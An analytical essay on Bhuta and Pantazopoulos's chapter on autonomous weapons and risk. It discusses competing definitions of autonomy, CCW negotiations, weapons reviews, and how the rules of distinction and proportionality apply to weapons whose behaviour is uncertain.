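# Nehal Bhuta on autonomous weapons, uncertainty and the regulation of risk

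## What were Bhuta and Pantazopoulos responding to?

The most common working definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some machines already come close. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, pointed to anti-missile defences such as the American Patriot and Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome, which human operators switch on, monitor and can override. Since 2012 governments, campaigners and lawyers have argued over weapons that would go further by choosing human targets on a battlefield where civilians are present. When the argument began, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, had no treaty devoted to such weapons.

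The international lawyers Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos joined that argument in 2016 with a book chapter, "Autonomy and uncertainty: increasingly autonomous weapons systems and the international legal regulation of risk". They ask what, if anything, international law requires of a state while it designs, tests and authorises such a weapon, before using it.

### The authors and the book

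Bhuta and Pantazopoulos were both at the European University Institute in Florence when the chapter came out. Bhuta had been professor of public international law there since 2012, and his *Curriculum Vitae* at the European University Institute lists Pantazopoulos among his doctoral students. Pantazopoulos's research, according to the University of Michigan Law School's *Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos*, dealt with the overlap between IHL and environmental law during and after armed conflict.

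Bhuta came to autonomous weapons from human rights work and from the debate about drones. He was a researcher at Human Rights Watch from 2005 to 2007, when he wrote mainly on the trials of Iraq's former leaders, and in 2013 he edited a policy paper on targeted killing and unmanned vehicles. Human Rights Watch later led the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which started about five years after Bhuta left its staff. He now holds the Chair of Public International Law at Edinburgh, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Nehal Bhuta*.

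Bhuta, Beck and colleagues collected fifteen chapters by lawyers, roboticists, philosophers and sociologists of science in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Cambridge University Press, 2016). The book grew out of a workshop that Bhuta convened near Florence on 24 and 25 April 2014, less than three weeks before states held their first international meeting on autonomous weapons. Its contributors did not share a position. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, chaired a committee that campaigned to bring robots under arms control, while Geoffrey Corn, a military lawyer, wrote on how to manage the "inevitability" of taking humans out of the loop.

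The chapter by Bhuta and Pantazopoulos is the twelfth, on pages 284 to 300. Its argument concerns the duties of states, which fits its place in the part headed "New frameworks for collective responsibility". A separate part covers the guilt of individual soldiers or commanders. In the only other chapter in the part on collective responsibility, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue much more bluntly that autonomous weapons are unlawful because the law obliges those who wage war to exercise discretion.

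### The rules that any weapon must meet

Most of the dispute is about four rules that states wrote down in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. In an ordinary case, they apply to an artillery commander who wants to destroy an enemy ammunition depot a few hundred metres from a row of houses.

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. The depot is a military objective because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The houses are civilian objects, so the commander may not aim at them. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as shelling the whole district because a depot is somewhere inside it, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

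Proportionality, also in Article 51, covers the harm done by shells that miss. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The same attack, with the same expected civilian deaths, might therefore be lawful if the depot supplies an offensive due the next morning, but unlawful if it is nearly empty. As Anderson and Waxman stress, commanders are judged on the information they had at the time, not on hindsight.

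Article 57 also requires the commander to take precautions in attack. The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a depot, and must choose the gun, the ammunition and the time to keep civilian harm as low as possible. Residents should get a warning unless circumstances do not permit one. If a spotter then reports that families are sheltering in the depot, and the expected harm has become excessive, the commander must cancel or suspend the attack.

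The fourth rule, Article 36, applies years earlier and to different people. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review, or Article 36 review. The review is fairly routine for a new howitzer, because the army can fire the gun on a range and measure where the shells land.

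### Risk and uncertainty

Those range measurements matter because they let the commander estimate roughly what harm to expect. Suppose that two shells in every hundred fly far enough off line to hit the houses, and that the commander plans to fire thirty. If each shot is independent, the chance that at least one hits a house is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent, and the expected number of hits is 0.6. These figures are invented, but an artillery officer could produce real ones. The commander still has to make a hard judgement about whether the harm is excessive.

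This is a situation of risk in the strict sense, in which nobody knows what will happen but people can estimate the probabilities. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues define the size of a risk in the usual way, as the likelihood of a harm combined with the severity of its consequences.

An AWS in the howitzer's place might find military vehicles with software trained on images. Its developers tested it in a desert, where it made few mistakes, but the army sends it to a wet, crowded town where farmers drive vehicles that appeared nowhere in the training images. The developers know its error rate in the desert but may have no sound basis for estimating one in the town. Economists usually call this uncertainty and reserve "risk" for cases where the probabilities can be estimated, a distinction they trace to Frank Knight's work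 in the 1920s.

The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp in practice than in theory. Trials in wet, crowded towns would turn some of the uncertainty into risk. Blanchard and colleagues allow for this by adding a criterion they call background knowledge, which covers the quality of the data behind an estimate, the validity of its assumptions and the extent of expert agreement. An estimate of two errors in a hundred is much better supported by ten thousand varied trials than by fifty similar ones. Blanchard and colleagues also treat the predictability of an AWS as a matter of degree, and doubt that any real system would be completely predictable or completely unpredictable.

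Bhuta and Pantazopoulos start from a broader sense of uncertainty than Knight's. They describe it as a problem "in several different registers" and begin with the conceptual one, which is that people disagree about what autonomy in a weapon is. But their subtitle refers to the regulation of risk, and Blanchard and colleagues cite the chapter among works that treat the regulation of AWS as risk management. That approach involves working out which assessments and safeguards would make breaches of IHL less likely.

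### A ban, or the law as it stands

The public debate began in November 2012 with two documents. A US Department of Defense directive set guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

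Readers disagreed even about what the American directive did. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, presents it as a general ban on use for five to ten years, with loopholes. Anderson and Waxman read it as an incremental set of instructions from a department that considers increasing automation, even to the point of autonomy in some circumstances, a legitimate aim.

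The case for a ban rested partly on the rules just described. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough or supply the human judgement that proportionality requires. It would also be hard to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for an unlawful killing, which would weaken the law's power to deter. Other reasons had little to do with IHL. A machine has no compassion for its victims, and a government that risks no soldiers may go to war more easily. The organisation accepted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but many experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. It wanted to act quickly because states are harder to persuade to give up a weapon once they have invested in it.

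The proposal quickly drew attention. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The next month Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, recommended that states adopt national moratoria. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that by November the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had agreed to hold a meeting of experts. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block agreement.

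Lawyers on the other side saw no gap in the law. Matthew Waxman, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, spoke at the first CCW meeting and afterwards told the Arms Control Association that existing law "already provides a robust framework" for new weapon technologies. Anderson and Waxman later argued at length that IHL covers every weapon, including those not yet invented. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if it is indiscriminate by nature, is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering to combatants, or has harmful effects that nobody can control, as a released virus does. Few weapons are unlawful on these grounds, and in their view autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. The remaining question is whether a particular system can comply with the law in a particular place. Distinction is hardly an issue over the open ocean with no civilians present, but it might be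 very difficult in a city.

Anderson and Waxman also objected that the ban rested on a forecast that no machine would ever satisfy IHL. They thought nobody had grounds for such a claim about decades of future engineering. A machine does not panic or want revenge, so it might one day do better than frightened soldiers. Their objection is fair against the legal argument for a ban, but it does not address the moral argument that a machine should never take the decision to kill. It also applies to the hope that such weapons will reduce civilian harm, since that is a forecast too.

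States took up both positions at the CCW's first meeting, which 87 countries attended in Geneva in May 2014. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No country argued vigorously for autonomous weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, although the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of their desirability. This is an advocate's account, but its list of the five states is easy to check.

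Attendance rose to 90 countries in April 2015. Bhuta attended as an invited expert and sat on the 14 April panel on the characteristics of these weapons, according to UNODA's *Réunion d’experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d’armes létales autonomes*. By then many delegations had taken up the phrase "meaningful human control". Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, counted 18 states that expressed interest in it during the opening debate, while France called it "too vague" and the United States kept its own phrase, appropriate human judgement. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine declared their support for a ban. Only the United States and Israel said openly that they might acquire fully autonomous weapons, and Israel suggested that careful use could improve compliance with IHL.

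Five governments at that meeting (Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) recommended Article 36 reviews to assess autonomous weapons. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thought reviews nowhere near sufficient, and the International Committee of the Red Cross told delegates that national reviews were no substitute for international limits. By the campaign's count, 94 countries attended a third meeting in April 2016 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016). It ended with a recommendation that a formal Group of Governmental Experts take over. The chapter appeared that August.

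The dispute over weapons reviews was the closest to Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's own subject. Article 36 is the only one of the four rules that applies while a weapon is still being developed. Its single sentence requires a state to determine whether using the weapon would be lawful, but does not specify how much testing is enough or what a reviewer should do when tests cannot settle how the weapon will behave. Even Anderson and Waxman, who defend the existing system, accept that reviews of highly automated weapons will have to start at the design stage and may need new methods of testing and verification.

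Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, argue that the debate has skipped the prior question of whether international law sets any standards or processes for the design, testing, verification and authorisation of AWS. They suspect that the deeper legal problems may lie there. They argue that if people define an AWS as a machine that already obeys IHL without human help, almost every question about its legality becomes a question about what engineers can build.

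## Why do they find the debate over "autonomy" confused?

The trouble starts with the word. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos reviewed the definitions in use at a recent CCW meeting of experts and found that military experts, computer scientists and humanitarian lawyers meant substantially different things by autonomy. Computer scientists did not agree among themselves either. It is easy to see how this happens. A roboticist may call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because it finds its own way round a room. An officer is more likely to care whether somebody has to approve the shot, and a lawyer whether a person made the judgement that the law requires. Time has not helped much: an analysis in 2022 found at least a dozen definitions from countries and organisations, according to Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*

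Bhuta and Pantazopoulos think the dispute over definitions reflects confusion, but also disagreement about what to regulate and bargaining over a pre-emptive ban. British military doctrine of 2017, for example, reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Nobody had built such a weapon, so the Ministry of Defence could declare in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, conclude that the wording appears to serve a political aim. Supporters of a ban have an incentive to define the term broadly, but a very broad definition would cover air defences that many states already own, and would probably lose those states' support.

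Negotiators bargain even over single words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* for January 2026 lists changes that the chair of the CCW's expert group had made to a draft. The chair replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life". The chair also put "identify" back in front of "select and engage", and then had to add a subparagraph because some feared the extra verb would narrow the category. Presumably they worried that if a human describes the target in advance, someone could claim that the weapon does not "identify" anything.

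### The law-abiding machine

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos criticize most sharply the picture of an AWS that finds, tracks and fires on a target without human intervention while complying with distinction, proportionality and precautions. They call this a "fantastic ideal type". In sociology, an ideal type is a pure case that nobody expects to find in reality.

If people take this picture as their definition, the machine complies with IHL by stipulation, and they can argue only about whether killing by machine offends human dignity. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos expect states, ethicists and lawyers to disagree reasonably about that. Meanwhile, a lawyer assessing a real weapon can only answer in the conditional: "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". For instance, a manufacturer might claim that its software can tell soldiers from farmers, and the lawyer would reply that, if so,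 the weapon can comply with the rule of distinction. Nobody has asked who tested the software, in what surroundings, or whether the law required the state to test it before authorising its use.

This criticism would be unfair to several official definitions. Neither the common working definition of an AWS nor the American one includes anything about obeying the law. The criticism is more convincing as an account of how people argue. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Heller argued that machines will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers do, and that once they comply at least as well, only objections of moral principle can remain. Some opponents of the weapons also argue on these terms. Heller quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who imagines a technologically perfect killer robot that fully respects the rules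 of war, and opposes it anyway. Both sides skip the years of design and testing that would come before such a machine, although Heller later proposes "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons.

### One munition under five definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries its own warhead and circles until it finds a target. With a radar-seeking version, such as Israel's Harpy, the best-known example, the crew sends the munition to an area where it detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. The crew chooses the area and the kind of radar, but the munition selects which radar it hits.

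Whether this is an autonomous weapon depends on whose definition one uses. Lundgren and Wood give the American, British and Red Cross definitions and the wording the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026. The Chinese description is the one Scientific American quoted in April 2024.

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Current? | Covers the munition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes in late September 2026, but under revision | Yes |
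| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | It has autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | It can understand higher-level intent and direction | No, a less strict version replaced it in 2022 | No |
| China, as quoted in 2024 | It can learn autonomously and expand its abilities beyond human expectations | China has since joined the consensus on the CCW wording | No |
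| CCW expert group, 2026 | It can identify, choose and strike a target with loss of life as the result, and no human operator has to step in | Yes | Yes, if it chooses among radars |

The first two are simple, because the munition selects its own target. Lundgren and Wood point out that this broad view also covers missile interceptors and landmines. The American wording may change. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post report that President Trump had ordered in June that the directive be updated within 90 days, and that the government had published no new version by late September.

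The old British definition does not cover the munition, because matching a signal to a library is very different from understanding a commander's intent. Lundgren and Wood say its replacement is still narrower than the American definition. The Chinese description also excludes the munition, as long as the munition's library stays fixed after launch.

The CCW wording is harder to apply to a radar-seeking munition, because it refers to loss of life and the munition is designed to destroy equipment. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair put an interpretation on record before the group adopted the text. Under that interpretation, a system's capability matters, regardless of its intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A warhead that can wreck a radar can kill the people operating it, so the munition qualifies. The chair added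 that the wording covers a system if personnel give it a class of targets and it determines which of them to attack, as opposed to personnel sending it against a particular formation they have selected.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text. Britain and China welcomed the group's report, according to the record of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye also joined the consensus, but stated that it took the definition as merely descriptive and the report as creating no new legal obligations. This reading makes a broad definition easier to accept because it gives the definition no legal effect.

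### Pictures of future weapons

*Present futures*, the concluding chapter of the 2016 volume, explains why an imaginary weapon can matter to policy. People who argue about a machine that does not exist have to picture it first, and that picture affects what they do now. It can win supporters for a project or make the public comfortable with something before it arrives. The chapter also quotes a warning that such visions may draw attention away from other possibilities and research programmes.

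The definitions give this some support. Scientific American reported in 2024 that Germany's definition required an autonomous weapon to be self-aware. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns against such weapons, joked that the weapon would have to wake up in the morning and decide to attack Russia by itself. A government that defines autonomous weapons this way has little reason to worry about what its army is buying this year. Israel urged other states to leave self-creating machines to science-fiction films. That is sound advice, but it also suits Israel's interests because the country sells loitering munitions.

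Scientific American described the weapons commanders could actually get as slow, clumsy drones that cost about $50,000, carry a few kilograms of explosive up to 50 kilometres, and compare sensor readings with stored profiles of tanks, radars and human beings. An official who has to decide how thoroughly to test such a drone gets little help from the comforting picture of a perfectly lawful robot or the frightening one of the Terminator.

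### Why unpredictability is easier to work with

The question Bhuta and Pantazopoulos put first, what the law requires before a weapon is used, does not depend on an agreed meaning of autonomy. A reviewer can start instead with unpredictability, the limit on how well people can foresee what a system will do in the conditions of its use. This avoids much of the dispute because unpredictability comes in degrees. A reviewer can ask how often a missile hits the wrong target without first finding the exact point at which a missile becomes an autonomous weapon.

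Two weapons may be equally autonomous under the American definition but differ greatly in how prone they are to error. Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst, told Scientific American that a weapon can recognise a powerful radar signal fairly easily, since a child walking down the street does not carry a radar in a backpack. He thought a weapon that relies on a camera was much more likely to make mistakes. Researchers have found that tiny changes to a picture can make software mistake an aircraft for a dog.

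Unpredictability also depends on the setting. The British military's Brimstone missile finds tanks by their radar signature. In 2007 the military hastily redesigned it for Afghanistan because it feared the missile might mistake a bus full of schoolchildren for a truckload of insurgents. The vehicles around the missile's targets had changed, though the missile was no more autonomous than before. Similarly, the radar-seeker is much easier to trust against an air-defence radar on an empty hill than against one on the roof of a block of flats in a city.

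States can write a rule in these terms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The same test could also apply to a landmine or a howitzer.

However, states have also negotiated over unpredictability. According to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the September talks revising the text, and deleted wording that required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The report relies on anonymous sources. If it is right, states accepted a common definition and then disagreed about predictability, which fits Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's suspicion that the deeper legal problems arise before the weapons are used.

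### What a treaty would still need

A treaty has to specify which weapons it covers, and unpredictability is a poor test for that. A government would have to study its weapon to learn whether the treaty applied, but the duty to study it might come from the treaty itself. The government could also declare the weapon predictable and ignore the rest of the treaty. So the treaty still needs a definition of an autonomous weapon system, and it should be based on something outsiders can check, such as whether an operator picks each target.

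Lundgren and Wood offer a way to do this. They judge a definition by how well it serves a given purpose, and want a broad base definition to which lawyers or engineers can add terms as needed. Theirs covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes combat dogs, and also soldiers, who could count as weapon systems on a very literal reading. The clause about working properly keeps a weapon under the rules when it breaks down. Further terms can separate weapons that target people from those that target equipment, or purely defensive systems from the rest.

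They also want the base definition to leave later arguments open. A definition that includes learning in the field, as the Chinese description does, would decide the argument for a ban in advance, because hardly anyone could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos object to the opposite problem, a definition that makes the weapon lawful from the start. Their criticism therefore still holds even though a treaty needs a definition, provided that the definition only settles which weapons the treaty covers. The treaty's other rules would then have to set stricter requirements for a camera-guided drone in a city than for a missile interceptor at sea.

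The definition need not come first, either. Bonnie Docherty, a human rights lawyer at Harvard, told Scientific American that disarmament negotiators often start from a working definition and settle the final one last. The CCW's members have made little progress beyond that starting point. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that in November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument with no clear content.

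### Dignity and the reliable machine

Focusing on unpredictability does not address the concerns of people who would object even to a perfectly predictable machine. Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, argued in the same 2016 volume that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, even if it is more accurate than a human. He thought a person should make each decision afresh, because otherwise the victim becomes an object for mechanised targeting. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer have similarly argued that the machine reduces its victim to a data point.

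This has some merit. People care how others reach decisions about them, as well as whether the decisions are correct. If a court used a very accurate program to convict defendants without hearing them, many people would think it had wronged even the guilty ones.

Heller disagrees. In his view, an autonomous weapon does not decide anything in the human sense, because it follows targeting rules given to it by people who have decided to kill. He also thinks the objection would apply equally to many attacks carried out by humans. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet does not know its victims, and neither do gunners returning fire at an artillery position located by radar. Most drone killings, he adds, are "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour looks suspicious but whose names nobody knows. Heller notes that the evidence that people fear death by machine more comes from drone attacks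 in Yemen, so it does not show that they fear autonomous weapons more than drones with human pilots. Someone under a falling bomb cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target, and might prefer the more accurate weapon.

The comparison with existing weapons is Heller's best argument, but someone who finds anonymous killing degrading may conclude from it that signature strikes are wrong too, as many critics have said. Heller also concedes that nobody can rebut a person who holds that machine killing is wrong whatever its results.

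Bhuta and Pantazopoulos object to a definition that leaves nothing but dignity to discuss. They do not dismiss dignity itself, and the volume gives it a whole part. The dignity objection is also stronger against some weapons than others. A radar-seeking munition may kill the radar's crew, but it searches for a radar, whereas other weapons would search for human bodies. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a complete ban on weapons of that second kind, largely because the ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at serious risk of unlawful attack. A state that accepted this ban, whether because of the risk or because of dignity, would still need a standard of predictability for weapons that search for radars and tanks.

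## How do the rules on attacks apply to a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain?

A commander who shells an ammunition depot has chosen the building and knows roughly when the shells will land, but one who launches a loitering munition against tanks knows only the type of target, the search area and how long the munition can stay in the air. It might hit a tank in an empty field after ten minutes, or a tank outside a clinic after five hours. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos ask what the law requires before a state uses such a weapon. The answer depends partly on what the rules on attacks will later require the commander to know.

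The rules on attacks apply to people. Article 57, for instance, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Once somebody has switched on an AWS, nobody picks the individual target, so people have to make their legal judgements beforehand. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, concludes that users must therefore make sure every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any changes they can reasonably foresee.

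States do not agree on when an attack begins. The ICRC thinks that it begins when a person activates the weapon, and that each engagement is a separate attack. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) point out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that the United States has argued that activation might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. This matters if, for example, a drone can fire six times. If each shot is an attack, the commander must find each one lawful. If all six are one attack, the commander may be able to weigh the total civilian harm against the total military advantage.

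### Distinction

The ban on indiscriminate attacks in Article 51(4) covers weapons that "cannot be directed" at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. The ban assumes the attacker has a fair idea of what the weapon will hit.

Some weapons would fail this test anywhere. Bruun and colleagues describe a workshop that their institute, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), held with 27 legal experts in November 2022. The experts agreed that the law already bans a weapon that is "predictably unpredictable", such as one that targets everything that moves. They disagreed about software that keeps learning after launch. Several thought such software made a weapon indiscriminate however an army used it, but a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the army had first tested and reviewed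 its ability to learn.

The ICRC is closer to the stricter camp. It compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". It is also suspicious of complex swarms, because people can describe their performance only with probability distributions. But that objection would also apply to artillery, since gunners use a probability distribution to describe where their shells will land. The difference is that gunners have good reason to expect their distribution to be accurate when they fire. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty", which is a better test.

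The meaning of "specific" is also disputed. Lawyers have traditionally read a "specific military objective" as one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some of the experts in Stockholm would let it cover a class, such as tanks, and the United States accepts that a weapon may engage targets its operator did not know of when activating it. Other experts pointed to Article 51(5), which forbids treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target for bombardment. The narrow reading would rule out radar-seeking munitions that armies already use. The broad reading is more practical, but compliance then depends on how well the weapon recognises the class.

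A weapon that recognises objects perfectly may still attack something that is not a military objective. An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is nearly always a military objective, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is one only while it does so. A munition could identify the truck correctly an hour after the soldiers had left. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to restrict the targets of AWS to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

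### What the surroundings do to an error rate

Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that a munition detects 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. If *T* is the number of targets in the area and *N* the number of other objects, the expected share of its flags that are right is roughly

0.95*T* / (0.95*T* + 0.02*N*).

The table gives the results for a quiet area, a crowded area, and a crowded area where the munition flags other objects at a different rate.

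| Targets | Other objects | Rate of wrong flags | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2% | 9.5 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 10 | 990 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 990 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 10 | 990 | 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |

About nine in ten of the munition's flags are right in the quiet area, but only about one in three is right in the crowded area, even though the munition itself is no worse. If it dives on the first thing it flags there, it will probably hit something that is not a target. To make 92 per cent of its flags right again among 990 other objects, its makers would have to cut the share of non-targets it flags from 2 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

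The last two rows add uncertainty about the error rate. The commander may know only that in this town the munition wrongly flags between 1 and 10 per cent of other objects. The share of correct flags then ranges from about 49 per cent down to 9 per cent. All of those figures look bad for an attack among civilians. In a quieter place with 40 other objects, the share would range from about 96 per cent down to 70 per cent, and the attack could be lawful at one end of that range and unlawful at the other.

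Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, gives a similar example in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point. His imaginary drone recognises armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He thinks a commander might still use it lawfully by launching it at night, when children would hardly ever be on a bus, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses park.

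These measures reduce the number of buses the drone encounters without making it any better at recognising them. They are sensible, but they work only because testers discovered that the drone mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. If it also mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles and nobody has tested it on ambulances, flying at night will not protect them.

### How many mistakes does distinction allow?

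Bruun and colleagues found no accuracy threshold or maximum failure rate in IHL. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that people who look for such limits misunderstand the rule of distinction, which governs attacks, not weapons. A rifle can be used lawfully even though it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Wood thinks it could be lawful even where bulldozers are present, if destroying the tanks is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available and the risk to civilians is not excessive. A commander should therefore ask whether a weapon "is predictable enough for a particular mission".

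His main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work there alongside the soldiers, and he supposes that the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and normally must use it if the bomb is the only alternative.

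Wood argues that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anybody in the legal sense. The attacker is the person who sent it, and that person is attacking a command centre whether they use the drone or the bomb. This is Wood's reply to the obvious objection that the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots, while the bomb kills the cleaner only because the cleaner happens to be there.

I find this persuasive for the building and much less so for an open road.

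As long as the drone stays inside the building, it cannot kill more civilians than the bomb would, however badly its software performs. A road with a thousand vehicles has no single objective like the command centre, and no walls to limit the number of mistakes. Wood also assumes that the attacker knows roughly how many mistakes to expect, but the attacker may not know this.

The ICRC would decide the road case differently. It considers launching an AWS against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, or if the user does not know what else could trigger them. Read strictly, this leaves no room to weigh a small risk against a vital objective. Wood is right that the Protocol tolerates some expected harm to civilians, but that harm must be "incidental", and it is hard to call harm to a bus incidental if the weapon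 was aimed at the bus.

Wood and the ICRC also disagree about surrender. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise someone who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. The ICRC replies that the same movements may look, to a sensor, like a soldier getting ready to shoot. Wood adds that the law judges attackers on what they could reasonably know, so a pilot need not notice a wounded man whom an infantryman in the trench would see. But he does not think an army can buy poor sensors and then plead ignorance. In his view, poor sensors restrict where an army may use the weapon.

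### Doubt

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary, quoted by Bruun and colleagues, tells commanders to get more information even if there is "only slight doubt". The American law of war manual, as revised in 2023, is more permissive. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, it allows attacks despite "some doubt" under certain conditions, and the hard practical question is when uncertainty makes an attack indiscriminate. Governments discussing autonomous weapons have offered phrases such as "sufficient assurance", which settle little. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) question treating certainty as a single threshold that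 an attacker either reaches or misses.

An AWS also makes it unclear whose doubt counts, because nobody may be looking at the object when the weapon strikes. Engineers can program the weapon to hold fire unless its confidence score exceeds a set level. Most of the experts in Stockholm agreed that such code could be an extra safeguard but should not replace a person's judgement. They had good reason, since software can give a high score to a wrong identification, especially when the object is unlike those in its training data. Raising the required score also makes the weapon hold fire on more real targets.

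Commanders therefore have to take the doubt into account at launch. A commander who knows that two flags in three will be wrong has good reason to doubt every object the munition will hit, even before it has found any of them.

In civil wars, where fighters often wear no uniform, Wood suggests programming the weapon to treat everyone as a civilian until it detects someone using a weapon against protected people or friendly troops. The weapon would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone. An army can accept this more easily with a machine, because a machine can wait for the other side to shoot first without risking a soldier's life.

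### Proportionality

Under Article 51(5), the commander must weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" against the anticipated advantage, and so must estimate both before attacking.

Trumbull's article for the Lieber Institute shows how an AWS can make both civilian harm and military advantage hard to predict. In its example, a munition searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. If it finds a tank on an open battlefield, there are probably no civilians nearby, but if the tank is driving through a town, there may be many. The military advantage can also change during the search. A tank may threaten a village at noon, but destroying it may bring little advantage once its side has agreed to withdraw.

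Suppose one attack is certain to kill two civilians, and another has a 10 per cent chance of killing twenty and otherwise kills nobody. Each kills two on average. The words "may be expected" leave open whether only the average matters.

There is a good case for using the average, because over hundreds of attacks it largely determines how many civilians die. The main alternative in ordinary speech is the most likely outcome, but that would be absurd here. The most likely number of deaths in the second attack is zero, so the commander could ignore the danger altogether. However, the average does not show the possibility of a massacre. A commander who ordered ten such attacks, each independent of the others, would have about a 65 per cent chance of killing twenty civilians at least once, and many people would want more than a modest advantage before accepting that risk.

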